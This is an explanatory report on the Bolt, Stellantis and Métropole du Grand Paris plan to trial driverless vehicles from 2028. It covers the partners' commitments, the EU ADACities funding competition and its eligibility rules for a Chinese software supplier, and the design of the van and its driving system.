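# The Bolt and Stellantis plan for autonomous vehicles in Greater Paris from 2028

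## The October 2026 announcement and what it commits to

On 23 October 2026 the ride-hailing company Bolt, the carmaker Stellantis and the Métropole du Grand Paris announced a plan to test driverless passenger vehicles on public roads north-west of Paris. The Métropole is the public body that groups Paris with 129 surrounding municipalities. The trial would begin in 2028 in no more than five municipalities. By 2030 the partners hope to reach about 30 and to be moving towards a commercial service. They have submitted the project to ADACities, a European Commission initiative for automated driving in cities. They still need funding, approvals and a confirmed supplier for the driving system (the sensors, computer and software that control the vehicle).

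The partners announced the plan in a joint press release, published on WebWire as *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis, together, aim to bring autonomous...*, and in short remarks at a government conference the same day. Some press reports have made the plan sound more settled than it is.

### What counts as driverless

Carmakers and regulators rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering body SAE International maintains. The levels differ mainly in what a human must do.

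At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Many cars on sale already have this level of assistance. Stellantis is working on a more capable version with Wayve, a British software company, and its chief executive thinks the partnership can reduce the cost and time of developing "Level 2++" assisted driving, according to Tessier (2026), in *Stellantis et Wayve*. The plus signs are an industry label for assistance that works on more kinds of road. They are not part of the SAE scale, and the driver still has to supervise.

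At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives, for instance in a motorway queue, and must take over when the system signals. This might suit a commuter who wants to read emails, but it is of little use to a ride-hailing company, which still needs a licensed driver awake behind the wheel.

The trade publication Just Auto defines Level 4 as operation without a human driver in defined conditions and environments. Within those conditions, the vehicle never needs a person aboard to take over. If a sensor breaks or fog comes down, a Level 3 system can pass control back to the driver, but a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself. A Level 5 vehicle would be able to drive anywhere a person can, but nobody sells one.

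Engineers call those set conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a developer has designed its driving system. Readers can learn very little from "Level 4" without knowing that domain, because the term can apply both to a shuttle that drives along one lane of a business park at 20 km/h and to a car that crosses a city at night in the rain. The Paris partners have not published an operational design domain, which would be hard to do before choosing the roads.

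A driverless service still needs paid staff. During tests, a safety operator rides in the vehicle and can take control. Bolt's first European tests, which began in Luxembourg in late November 2026, have a safety operator aboard, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Robotaxis au Luxembourg*. Remote assistance, which normally continues after the safety operator has gone, is help from staff at a distance who advise or authorise the vehicle when it is stuck. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, an assistant looks through the cameras and confirms that the vehicle may cross the white line, and the vehicle then drives itself past. The number of vehicles one assistant can look after greatly affects whether the service ever costs less than a car with a driver.

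The partners mention neither job when describing the 2028 phase, so it is unclear whether the first passengers would travel with an employee in the front seat. Loupia (2026) writes in *Bolt et Stellantis préparent des véhicules autonomes dans le Grand Paris* that residents could call a vehicle "sans conducteur" (without a driver) from 2028, which goes further than the partners' own description.

### The companies and the public body

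Bolt is an Estonian company that Markus Villig founded in 2013. It offers ride-hailing, scooter rental, food delivery and car-sharing in over 600 cities across more than 50 countries, according to Dealerfloor's *Stellantis and Bolt join forces for autonomous vehicles*. French law classes its rides as VTC, private-hire cars with a driver. Bolt brings customers, an app and experience of matching cars to trips, and relies on other companies for the vehicles and the driving systems.

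The carmaker Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot, Citroën, Opel, Fiat and Jeep, is contributing its L4-Ready Platform, a vehicle base built to accept another company's Level 4 driving system. Stellantis and Bolt had already agreed in December 2025 to work together on driverless vehicles in Europe.

So neither company supplies the driving system. It might come from Pony.ai, a Chinese developer that is already working with both companies in Luxembourg. James Peng, Pony.ai's founder and chief executive, said in a statement that Stellantis published that the three companies would validate Pony.ai's technology in local traffic there. The wording of the release shows that Pony.ai's position in Paris is weaker.

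The Métropole du Grand Paris, the least familiar of the partners, is easy to confuse with the Île-de-France region, which covers a much larger area, and with Île-de-France Mobilités, the authority that organises public transport across that region. The Métropole does not run the buses or the metro. In a council decision on joining EIT Urban Mobility, a European innovation body, it cited the article of French local-government law that lets it act against air pollution and for the energy transition, including through public action for sustainable mobility. That seems a reasonable legal basis for an experiment, but a rather weak one for running a transport service.

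The summary of Boursorama's *Stellantis, Bolt et Grand Paris veulent lancer des services de mobilité autonome* (2026) wrongly names the third partner as "la région Île-de-France", although the headline correctly names Grand Paris. The error matters because the regional authorities have a different policy on driverless vehicles. Île-de-France Mobilités, whose president Valérie Pécresse also heads the region, presented a plan for shared shuttles in September 2026. Kapela (2026), in *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome*, summarized its position as supporting autonomous vehicles but not planning for robotaxis. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that passengers book for individual trips, usually through an app.

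The Métropole often runs experiments, and its president, Patrick Ollier, counts more than 70 in ten years. Many belong to a programme of "metropolitan innovation districts", in which member municipalities lend their streets and buildings to young companies. The 2025 round had 18 projects. Those in the town of Sucy-en-Brie included an indoor lamp that imitates daylight, a tool for analysing public contracts and a connected "walking bus" for schoolchildren (Métropole du Grand Paris, 2025). An electric car-sharing trial, whose terms went before the 205-member council in June 2026, is closer in kind to the Bolt project (Métropole du Grand Paris, *Projet européen STEER-NWE*, 2026). Putting driverless vehicles in traffic is a much larger undertaking than any of these, but Nathalie Van Schoor, who directs the Métropole's services, presented the project as the next in the series. She said that autonomous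 mobility had seemed to the Métropole mature enough to try out on its territory.

### What the partners put in writing

The project is formally called the Greater Paris Autonomous Driving Living Lab. "Living Lab" is a term Bolt was already using. In June 2026, in WebWire's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*, the companies described Bolt's strategy of using public-facing "Living Labs" to test automated vehicles in real city conditions. The label fits the October text, in which the partners speak of introducing services "by experimentation".

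The partners describe two phases. From 2028 they would deploy vehicles in up to five municipalities and assess the vehicles' performance, safety, fit with public transport, and economic, social and environmental effects. In the second phase they would "assess the conditions for a potential wider deployment", with the ambition of moving towards commercial operations by 2030, subject to approvals. They promise to examine whether expansion makes sense, but not to try to expand or to run a commercial service in 2030.

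The release is also inconsistent about the number of municipalities in that second phase, with "beyond 30" in its subtitle and "around 30" in its opening paragraph. Most press reports use about 30, which seems the safer reading, though the difference matters little because both figures describe an ambition. Thirty municipalities would be a bit under a quarter of the Métropole's 130, while five is just under 4%.

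The partners have not publicly named the five towns. They give only the general area, north-west Greater Paris, and plan to work out suitable routes with "participating municipalities". It is unclear whether any town has signed up. Clichy, which is in that area, is preparing a separate European bid with the taxi company G7 and the French manufacturer Milla (Olivier, 2026, *Clichy veut des robotaxis*). Clichy could still join the Bolt trial, but the other bid makes it a less obvious candidate than its location would suggest.

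The partners want the vehicles to fill gaps in the transport network. They argue that some trips in Greater Paris, which has 7.2 million inhabitants, remain awkward even with the construction of the Grand Paris Express, a set of new metro lines around the capital. They name four kinds: the first and last mile (between a station and someone's door), travel outside peak hours, access to workplaces, and major events. *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028* (Kapela, 2026) adds the mobility of elderly people.

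These uses place different demands on the driving system and the fleet. Off-peak travel is probably the easiest fit because traffic is light, buses are rare, and a few vehicles can noticeably help the people who use them, though much of the driving would be in the dark. The last mile at rush hour is harder because a suburban train sets down hundreds of passengers at once and a small fleet can carry only a few of them. Major events look hardest because they bring crowds in the roadway, temporary closures and police officers directing traffic by hand, all of which a developer might well exclude from an early operational design domain. If the partners have to choose, they will probably drop major events first.

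They also leave open what sort of service this would be. Kapela's headline uses the word "robotaxis", while the partners refer to "autonomous mobility services" and Villig calls the project "a shared service around local needs". These descriptions, along with the mention of routes, could fit anything from a car that collects one passenger at home to a small shuttle that several people board at fixed points. The two would be very different for passengers and for the drivers who now do this work.

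The division of labour is more definite. The Métropole will coordinate the project with local authorities, supply the framework for the experiment, identify uses and oversee the evaluation. Bolt, through its unit Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, will lead service integration and deployment planning, which means combining the vehicle, driving system and app into a service residents can use. Stellantis will provide the vehicles and the engineering. The list of roles does not cover who would own the fleet, employ the remote assistants or be responsible for a crash. The Métropole will also generate evidence for future decisions "by the competent authorities", which means others will decide whether the vehicles may carry passengers.

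The partners write that Pony.ai "has been identified as a potential provider" of the driving technology. EconoTimes' *Bolt and Stellantis Target 2028 Start for Greater Paris Autonomous Pilot* (2026) notes that this is not a confirmed selection. Kapela, however, lists Pony.ai as a member of the alliance and writes that it will bring its software. The technology site Clubic names WeRide, a competitor of Pony.ai, instead in a line it prepared for sharing Loupia's article on social media. The partners are firmer about the components than about the company, writing that the technology "will be powered by" Hyperion and Halos, a computing architecture and a safety system from the chipmaker Nvidia.

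The word "potential" matters because the partners can only partly prepare an application for approval until they choose a driving system. That system largely determines the operational design domain, and an authority examines safety evidence for a particular system in a particular vehicle. Stellantis is also keeping its options open. *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s'allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes* (Kapela, 2026) reports that Stellantis announced a separate project in France with Wayve, Nvidia and Uber on the same day. Politics may also have contributed to the cautious wording, although no partner has given that as the reason. The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, told the conference that autonomous vehicles must respect French digital and industrial sovereignty, which is an awkward requirement for a Chinese supplier.

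### The evaluation

The partners promise an independent evaluation of the first deployment, under five headings:

- operational safety
- service quality and user acceptance
- effects on mobility and integration with public transport
- social and environmental effects
- the economic and operational conditions for any later deployment

This list is sensible and broader than a company testing its own technology would need. It covers most of the questions a mayor might ask. But the partners have published only headings, without thresholds such as a maximum waiting time, a cost per trip or an acceptable rate of incidents, so there is no way yet to tell what result would count as a failure.

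The evaluation's independence is also only a promise so far. The Métropole oversees the evaluation framework and is also a partner in the project. That need not be a problem if an outside institute does the evaluation and publishes it, but the partners have not named one. They say "aggregated operational data" from the pilot will support the evaluation. Aggregated data is enough to judge punctuality or demand, but it is less useful for judging safety, because an evaluator would want a record of each time a safety operator intervened or a vehicle stopped in the road.

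### What Bolt asked for at the conference

The conference was the Assises du véhicule autonome, which the Ministry of Transport held at the Cité internationale universitaire in Paris. It brought together public operators and private companies, most of which had only three minutes each to present themselves, according to Kapela (2026) in *Véhicule autonome*. Bolt's speaker was Charlotte Eisner, responsible for commercialisation and strategic partnerships, who gave the only fleet size anyone has given for the plan. She said Bolt is ready to invest and to launch up to 33 vehicles at first to test the service, but needs a clear path to large-scale commercial operations to go further.

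Thirty-three is small compared with Bolt's other figures. In September 2026, Bolt and the American carmaker Lucid said they wanted to put 25,000 robotaxis on European roads, and Bolt aims for 100,000 by 2035. San Vicente (2026) points out in *25 000 taxis autonomes en Europe* that the Lucid plan came with no budget, firm order or timetable. Thirty-three is probably the better guide to what Bolt would do in the near term, because the company says it is prepared to pay for that many.

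The 33 vehicles, spread over five municipalities, would average between six and seven per municipality. If each vehicle made 20 trips a day, a figure assumed here only to give a sense of scale, the fleet would make 660. That is enough to learn how long people wait, whether they like the service and what a trip costs to provide. Passenger surveys could show whether riders would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. But 660 trips a day is far too few to have a measurable effect on congestion or air quality across the area, so the evaluators would mostly have to estimate environmental effects by extrapolating from individual trips.

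Eisner's condition is in tension with the Métropole's plan. Bolt wants to see a route to large-scale operation before it pays for more vehicles, while the Métropole wants the results of the first phase before anyone decides on a wider one. Both positions are reasonable, since a company does not want to fund a demonstration that leads nowhere and a public body should not promise expansion before it has seen the evidence. Together, though, they could leave the project at 33 vehicles, with each side waiting for the other. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance which results would lead to expansion, but the five headings do not specify them.

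Eisner also called for lighter regulation, though Kapela does not report which rules she had in mind. She could have meant fewer requirements, or a way for Level 4 vehicles to get approval for commercial use instead of a new permit for each trial. Most of the companies at the Assises asked for the second, as did at least one public operator. Gilles Taussin, head of innovation at the Paris transport operator RATP, said that after several experiments he needed an approved Level 4 vehicle to take the next step. The government seems willing to meet this request. It announced a national approval framework by the first half of 2027 and a single point of contact for project developers. It made no comparable offer to relax safety requirements, and Tabarot said that autonomous vehicles make sense only if they improve road safety.

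The minister's priorities only partly overlap with the Bolt project. He wants the technology to meet everyday needs, above all in thinly populated areas, whereas the partners propose to study it in a "dense urban environment". But he named automated passenger cars as one of three priority uses, alongside shuttles and urban deliveries, provided they complement taxis and VTC. He prefers to call the automated cars "véhicules de transport automatisé", or VTA, because in his view a taxi driver's work involves more than getting someone from one place to another.

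### How firm each statement is

The table below classifies a statement as firm if the partners have already done what it describes or have taken it on without reservation, conditional if it depends on a decision that someone still has to make, and aspirational if the partners present it as a hope.

| Statement | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The partners have submitted the project to ADACities | Firm | Nothing further; a submission does not bring selection or money |
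| The Métropole coordinates, Bolt integrates the service, Stellantis provides vehicles | Firm as a division of tasks | The trial taking place |
| An independent evaluation covers the first deployment | Firm as a promise | The trial taking place; the choice of an evaluator |
| Vehicles run in up to five north-western municipalities from 2028 | Conditional | Willing municipalities, routes, approvals and a driving system |
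| Pony.ai supplies the driving system | Conditional | A decision by the partners |
| Bolt launches up to 33 vehicles | Conditional | The trial taking place; 33 is a ceiling |
| Bolt goes beyond 33 vehicles | Conditional | A clear path to large-scale commercial operation |
| The service reaches about 30 municipalities by 2030 | Aspirational | Results of the first phase and new approvals |
| The partners move towards commercial operation by 2030 | Aspirational | The same, plus a business case for the companies |
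| The vehicles fill gaps in public transport | Aspirational | What the trial finds |
| Other European cities adopt the model | Aspirational | Success in Paris |

Only the first of the firm statements describes something that has happened. The other two assign work within a trial that has not yet been approved, and the announcement sets no obvious penalty for any partner if the trial never begins. The 2028 launch is therefore conditional rather than a firm commitment. This is normal for a project at this stage, and the partners have been fairly open about it.

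The schedule is also tight. According to EconoTimes, Stellantis and Bolt set 2029 as their initial target for production when they announced their European agreement in December 2025, so vehicles on the road near Paris in 2028 would have to come from a small early batch. If the first phase starts in 2028 and the expansion is to be in place by the end of 2030, the partners have less than three years, or barely two if they start late in 2028, to run and evaluate the trial, persuade about 25 more municipalities and obtain the approvals.

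### The weeks after the announcement

The clearest development since October is that Bolt has started its Luxembourg tests, its first with robotaxis, as Cimino (2026) reported on 5 December in *Les premiers robotaxis de Bolt circulent en Europe*. The tests use Pony.ai's driving system, which gives Pony.ai an advantage if the partners choose a supplier for Paris. The partners will learn something about the software and Bolt's operations in European traffic, but little about the Stellantis vehicle, because the test cars are five electric SUVs from Arcfox, a Chinese make.

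The partners do not appear to have announced a selection by ADACities, a final choice of driving system or a list of municipalities, and no mayor appears to have publicly sought one of the five places. Île-de-France Mobilités does not appear to have commented either. Its own programme is also due to start in 2028, with on-demand shuttles at Paris-Saclay, south-west of the capital, and a target of more than 100 shuttles by 2030 on a budget of €20 million a year. The silence may simply reflect that the Bolt trial is two years away. But the partners want to test how their vehicles fit with public transport, and a shared ticket or a timed connection with the last bus is hard to arrange without Île-de-France Mobilités, which organises the buses.

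## ADACities, the European programme the project applied to

The partners submitted the project to ADACities as an expression of interest, a non-binding document in which a city outlines its proposal to the European Commission. Funding is available only through a separate competition, which closes on 16 February 2027 and offers about €15 million in total for all the winning cities. To enter, Greater Paris would almost certainly have to join a consortium with cities in other countries. Its choice of driving software could also be an obstacle, because EU rules bar companies established in China from this type of grant.

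### What the Commission launched

ADACities, short for Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities, is part of the Apply AI Strategy, the European Commission's plan for getting European industry and public services to use artificial intelligence. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, announced the programme in June 2026 at a Brussels forum of the European Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Alliance. According to the Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026), Europe lags behind its global competitors in putting driverless vehicles on the road. The Commission wants the technology to become a profitable business for the European car industry. It also hopes for safer roads, cleaner air and better first- and last-mile connections, including on the outskirts of cities.

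The initiative covers robotaxis, shuttles for public transport and "advanced Level 4 point-to-point navigation", according to Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026). The last seems to mean cars that can drive themselves from one address to another. The Paris partners have not publicly chosen between a car for one passenger and a small shared shuttle, but either would fit the initiative.

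The fleet target is harder to meet. Each participating city is to aim for at least 100 driverless vehicles by 2030, although the Commission has not presented this as a condition of entry. Bolt has offered up to 33 at first. The partners also hope to reach about 30 municipalities by 2030. A fleet of 100 would give each municipality three or four vehicles, about half as many as each of the first five would get from a fleet of 33. Keeping the density of the first phase would take about 200 vehicles, and none of the partners has mentioned a fleet of that size for Paris.

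Cities originally had until 30 September to respond, according to *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published*, a notice from the CCAM Partnership, the EU's research partnership on automated mobility. The Commission later extended the deadline to 20 October. It also opened a survey in which organisations without a consortium could describe what they offered and look for partners. Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole announced their plan three days after the extended deadline, when it was too early to know how it compared with the others.

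### What the Commission learned from 39 submissions

The European Commission received 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships. *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, which the Commission published on 4 December 2026, summarises them without naming or ranking the cities or announcing a shortlist. Greater Paris is presumably one of the 39, since the partners said on 23 October that they had already submitted the project.

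Some of the partnerships have already run automated passenger services, while others are still preparing routes, operating arrangements and the conditions for testing. Judging by what the partners have published, Greater Paris is one of the less advanced, with no routes, no named municipalities and no confirmed driving system. But it has a large carmaker and a ride-hailing company with an established app, which should help if the Commission wants projects that could grow.

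Applicants also reported that differences between national approval procedures complicate deployment, particularly across borders. Bolt will know the problem well, as it is testing in Luxembourg and hopes to operate in France and elsewhere. For a trial confined to Greater Paris, the French procedure matters far more than the differences between countries. But a consortium with pilots in five countries needs approval under five procedures, and the slowest could delay the shared results.

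Paying for a service after the test phase may be the hardest of the problems the applicants raised. A small driverless fleet is expensive per trip because the costs of preparing the routes, adapting the software and staffing a control room are spread over only a few vehicles. During a pilot, a grant or a company's development budget can cover these costs. Afterwards, the operator needs higher fares, a public subsidy or many more vehicles. Bolt's demand for a clear path to large-scale operation reflects the same concern from a private company's perspective. The Paris partners have not explained who would pay once the trial ends.

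Many of the applicants want driverless vehicles to complement existing public transport. The European Commission concludes that accessibility, fares and reliable connections matter as much as the performance of the vehicles. The Paris partners have described a similar purpose, so this aim does little to distinguish their bid. They have not published a fare, and Île-de-France Mobilités, the regional transport authority, is not a partner. A bid signed by the city's transport authority would be stronger in this respect.

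### The competition for the money

The funding comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme, through the call HORIZON-BRIDGING-2027-01-10. The call belongs to a group named Bridging Actions 2027, worth €260 million in total, according to *Horizontal Activities and Cross-Cutting AI Funding Opportunities* by Euresearch, the Swiss contact point for EU research funding. Euresearch's list of open calls, *Topic Preview* (2026), gives the ADACities call a budget of €15 million for a single grant. Applications opened on 20 October, the day the expressions of interest closed. The Commission is due to hold a networking session on 10 December for cities and companies that want to apply.

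The detailed conditions below come from a draft that the European Commission circulated in May 2026, *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Horizontal Activities* (2026). Euresearch's October list matches the draft on the type of grant, the budget and the single award, but the Commission could have changed other details before it opened the call.

One consortium would run five to seven city pilots in at least five countries. At least one pilot would have to link neighbouring cities on either side of an EU border, to test whether vehicles and services can work under two sets of national rules. Greater Paris is far from any border, so another member would have to supply that pilot. Because the pilots must cover at least five countries, a project with five would normally have room for only one French city, and a project with seven could hardly have more than two or three. The Paris partners'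 closest rivals may therefore be French, including Clichy if it pursues its separate bid under ADACities.

The vehicles would have to be electric and drive at Level 4. By the end of the project, the technology should reach level 8 on the EU's nine-step scale of technical maturity, which the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) defines as "system complete and qualified". Level 9 is a system proven in actual operation. So the EU would pay to get a service ready for regular use, but not to run it for years. The tasks in the draft fit this reading, and include prototype equipment, integration with the transport system, first demonstrations in real traffic, and plans for expansion and financing. The Commission expects applicants to seek other public money and industrial investment for the deployment itself.

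Applicants would also have to use a common European method for evaluating automated mobility. This could help Greater Paris, where the partners have yet to set any measures. The method should let mayors compare the Paris results with those of other cities, which is difficult if each trial defines interventions or passenger satisfaction differently.

The most demanding condition for a software company is that all the pilots would have to share data, AI models and experience. They would do so through a scheme that the participants agree among themselves, perhaps run by a neutral organisation. The trained model that drives the car and the recordings used to train it are among a developer's most valuable assets. The scheme is supposed to protect companies' interests, and they could probably negotiate something modest, such as pooling recordings of difficult junctions or reports of failures. Even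 this would go beyond the aggregated data that the Paris partners have offered.

### How far €15 million would go

An equal split of €15 million would give seven pilots about €2.1 million each, or five pilots €3 million each. The cities would not receive all of this, because the consortium also has to pay for coordination, data sharing and joint evaluation. The table deducts a fifth of the grant for these shared tasks, a share chosen only for illustration, and divides the rest by the 33 vehicles Bolt has mentioned.

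| Number of pilots | Equal share of the grant | Share after shared costs | Amount per vehicle with 33 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €3.0 million | €2.4 million | about €73,000 |
| 6 | €2.5 million | €2.0 million | about €61,000 |
| 7 | €2.1 million | €1.7 million | about €52,000 |

Each amount would be a useful but small contribution, because it would have to cover the whole pilot and not just the purchase of vehicles. The partners would need engineers to adapt the driving system, safety operators during testing, remote assistants, insurance, charging points and somewhere to keep the fleet. If every pilot reached the 2030 target of 100 vehicles, the full €15 million would come to between €21,000 and €30,000 per vehicle, so the Commission clearly does not intend this grant to pay for the fleets.

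Île-de-France Mobilités' annual shuttle budget of €20 million exceeds the ADACities grant for all the cities. The EU has set aside €100 million for a different large-scale demonstration of automated mobility, also a single project, according to the CCAM Partnership's *European Commission adopted the main Horizon Europe work programme for 2026-2027*. Ufuk Avrupa (2026), the Turkish contact point for Horizon Europe, notes in its guide that applications for that group of calls closed on 8 October 2026. The winner of the ADACities grant would have to coordinate with the larger project, but could not simply draw on its budget.

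The timing also limits how much the grant could help. After the February deadline, the Commission has to assess the proposals and sign a contract with the winner, so the money would probably not arrive before the second half of 2027. The Paris partners want vehicles on the road in 2028, so they would have to begin choosing routes and preparing the vehicle before knowing whether the EU will contribute. The grant may be more useful to them as official backing and a way to learn from other cities than as a source of money.

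### Why five to seven places out of 39 is not a probability

Dividing five to seven places by 39 submissions gives between 13% and 18%. The two figures count different groups, so the result is not Greater Paris's chance of receiving a grant.

The number of cities in the competition could be well above or below the 39 that sent expressions of interest. The European Commission confirmed in December that other cities may still apply, and some of the 39 may decide not to, particularly once they see how much work a Horizon Europe application involves. The draft also lets cities host pilots if they are in non-EU countries associated with Horizon Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

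The Commission will also choose one consortium rather than select five to seven cities separately, so a city must join a consortium to have a chance. If four consortia apply with equally good proposals, each city in them has a one-in-four chance, however many expressions of interest the Commission received. For Greater Paris, the quality of its partners in other countries may matter as much as that of its own plan, and it has not publicly named any.

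The expression of interest should still help, because in the draft the Commission encourages applicants to choose their cities from those that responded. The pilots should cover different kinds of urban area, so a consortium that needs a large, dense city might well consider Greater Paris. But it might equally prefer a place that already has test routes and a permit.

### A Chinese driving system in an "EU-centric" project

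The Commission wants ADACities partnerships to be "EU-centric", with European carmakers and technology at the core, "without excluding international collaboration". According to WebWire, the driving system under consideration for Paris would combine Pony.ai's Chinese software with Nvidia's American computing technology. Whether this is EU-centric depends on which part of a driverless vehicle is considered its core.

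There is a good case that the project qualifies. All three partners are European, including Stellantis, which has its registered seat in the Netherlands and builds many of its vehicles in Europe. The partners would supply the vehicle, the booking app, the service and the evaluation, and Bolt and Stellantis would keep the relationship with customers. The Commission has explicitly left room for foreign partners. It also wants European carmakers to find a profitable business in driverless vehicles, and Stellantis could do so sooner by fitting a working foreign system to its own vehicle than by waiting for a European one. On this view, Pony.ai is a supplier like the foreign companies from which carmakers already buy important components.

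The case against the project rests on the driving system, which is what makes the vehicle driverless. If the software comes from China and the computer that runs it from the United States, Europe supplies the vehicle and the service but not the most valuable technology. The Commission has linked ADACities to its policy of technological sovereignty, which includes European semiconductors and cloud computing. An evaluator who takes that aim seriously could give the project a poor mark even if every participant was legally eligible.

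Pony.ai also faces a legal problem. The ADACities grant is an Innovation Action, the Horizon Europe category for projects that bring new products or services close to the market. Under the general rules in the European Commission's May 2026 annexes, companies established in China cannot take part in any Innovation Action. The ban includes subcontractors, partners that receive no EU money, and outside organisations that contribute equipment or services free of charge. The Commission can grant exceptions case by case if it has a reason, but the lack of a cheaper or quicker alternative may not be enough.

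Under the May draft for ADACities, a Pony.ai subsidiary established in an EU country might be able to take part, although its Chinese parent could not. The annexes contain a further restriction on companies that are based in Europe but under Chinese control, but the Commission applies it only where the conditions of a particular call state it, and the May draft does not. The Next Web (2026) reported that European partners must show that their collaborators are not owned or controlled by Chinese entities, which is stricter than the annexes. Corvinus University's *Key Changes in the Horizon Europe 2026–2027 Work Programme* is more accurate, warning that European companies under Chinese control may be ineligible in sensitive calls.

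The Commission may well treat this call as sensitive, because its list of critical technologies for such restrictions includes artificial intelligence, advanced sensing, and robotics and autonomous systems, all of which a driverless car uses. The May draft is unclear about which companies would be eligible. It states that the city consortia "should involve European entities", as set out in eligibility conditions "defined above", but the table above that passage has no special eligibility conditions for ADACities. The most natural reading is that the general rules apply. A stricter reading is that every carmaker and technology provider has to be European, though "should involve" could allow a consortium to include other companies alongside European ones.

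The partners could argue instead that buying a finished driving system does not make its seller a participant, since the list of excluded roles does not include ordinary equipment suppliers. That argument is stronger for a camera or a computer than for a driving system, which the developer would have to adapt to the Stellantis vehicle and the streets of north-west Paris, then update throughout the trial. Much of that looks like subcontracted project work. A consortium would be unwise to rely on this argument without asking the Commission first.

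#### Cybersecurity and data

A driverless car constantly films the street, sends data to its operator and receives new software. Anyone who controls the system could collect images of sensitive places or, in the worst case, stop a whole fleet in traffic. These risks exist with any supplier, but governments worry more when the supplier comes from a country whose laws could force it to cooperate with the state.

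The EU has already addressed a similar concern in mobile networks. The Horizon Europe annexes bar network equipment makers that the EU considers "high-risk suppliers" from certain calls. The assessment covers a company's ownership, its links to a foreign government, the laws of its home country and its security practices. This rule does not exclude Pony.ai, because the company does not make mobile network equipment. The Commission's May draft also applies the rule to a call for a media platform but not to ADACities.

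The wording is looser for cars. The Commission expects ADACities applicants to comply with the objectives of EU cybersecurity policy, "including for Connected and Automated Vehicles", but does not list forbidden suppliers in the draft. An evaluator would therefore have grounds to question a Chinese driving system, but no automatic reason to reject it. The partners could offer to keep all data in Europe, let independent experts inspect the software and give a European company control over updates. These measures would deal with some of the practical risks but would not change who owns the developer.

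Mandatory sharing complicates the matter because Pony.ai would have to open some of its data and models to the other pilots and could gain access to theirs. The Commission's stated reasons for excluding Chinese companies from Innovation Actions include the unwanted transfer of intellectual property to China. European developers in the same consortium might also have this concern and could insist on narrower sharing or on leaving Pony.ai out. Other cities would also have to consider whether one disputed supplier could endanger the whole application.

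#### The American chips and the choice of supplier

Nvidia is a smaller problem because Horizon Europe is open to organisations from any country unless a specific rule excludes them, and the annexes contain no general ban on American companies. American companies do not normally qualify for funding, but Nvidia could take part without EU money or sell its products to the consortium. The objection to American chips is therefore mostly about how European the project would be.

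Stellantis could also get the software from Wayve, its British partner in a separate French project with Uber. The United Kingdom is associated with Horizon Europe, so Wayve could in principle receive funding under the general rules. Choosing Wayve would avoid the eligibility problem of a Chinese supplier, though an evaluator might still ask whether a project with a British developer is "EU-centric". The Paris project would still use American chips, because Nvidia is also part of the Uber project. The Paris partners would also lose some of the benefit of Bolt's work with Pony.ai in Luxembourg.

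They could also keep Pony.ai and run the trial without Horizon Europe money. Given the size of the grant, this might be reasonable for Bolt and Stellantis, but less attractive to the Métropole, which wants its project to inform other European cities. If they want the money, they have about ten weeks from early December to find a consortium and agree with it on who would supply the driving system.

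## The van, the driving software and the Luxembourg trial

The partners do not have to choose a driving system yet because Stellantis is designing its vehicle to work with more than one. A van for Greater Paris would have a Stellantis base, driving software from Pony.ai or a competitor, an Nvidia computer and a link to Bolt's booking app. The Stellantis van has not yet joined the tests in Luxembourg.

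### A van that can accept a driving system

When Stellantis (2025) announced its partnership with Bolt, it named two bases for driverless vehicles: the eK0, a medium-size electric van, and STLA Small, a platform for small cars. The van looks more likely for Paris because the companies chose a midsize van for Luxembourg and Bolt wants a shared service. Stellantis already sells passenger versions of its medium-size van, such as the Peugeot e-Traveller, with up to nine seats including the driver's.

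Much of the work on the van involves replacing the driver as a backup. In an ordinary van, the driver can press the pedal harder if the brake booster fails, and can still turn the wheel with some effort if the power steering fails. A driverless van needs a second way to brake and steer.

For braking, engineers can fit two electronically controlled units, each able to slow the vehicle without the other. For steering, they can use an electric motor with two sets of windings and two control circuits, so that some steering force remains after a fault. The brakes, steering, sensors and computer all need electricity, so the van also needs two separate low-voltage supplies and a switch that isolates a short circuit. After a fault, these backups only have to work long enough for the van to clear a junction and stop somewhere safe. Stellantis mentioned "system redundancies" only in general terms in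 its 2025 announcement, so it is unclear which of these designs it has chosen.

The sensors need rigid mounts with a clear view in every direction. ArenaEV describes an official picture of the Luxembourg van with cameras and other sensors on a roof rack, which suits a prototype. On a production vehicle, Stellantis would probably want the mounts in the bodywork to limit movement. If a sensor turns by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres from its true position, roughly half a lane. The mounts also need power, data cables and a way to clean the lenses.

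The last requirement is an electronic interface between the driving computer and the van. The computer requests a steering angle and a rate of acceleration or braking. The van's controllers carry out the request and report back the speed, the movement of the wheels and any fault. The interface also has to cover a driver's routine tasks, such as switching on the lights or checking that the doors are shut. It needs strong protection because an intruder who could send commands through it could steer the van.

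A standard interface makes it easier to change software supplier, but a new developer still has to measure how the van brakes and corners, both empty and with eight people aboard, and find out where the bodywork blocks the sensors' view. It then has to adjust the software and repeat many of the safety tests. Stellantis can therefore prepare the brakes, steering and power supply for Paris before it knows who will provide the software, but the final sensor positions and much of the safety evidence have to wait until it does.

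### Pony.ai's seventh-generation system

The Luxembourg cars use Pony.ai's seventh-generation driving system, which the company presented in April 2025. The system has 34 sensors, including nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives a precise three-dimensional outline of the vehicle's surroundings. Cameras are needed to detect colour and writing, for example on traffic lights and road signs. Radar measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. The sensors overlap on purpose, because a low sun that dazzles a camera has much less effect on a lidar or a radar. The remaining sensors include microphones, which can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

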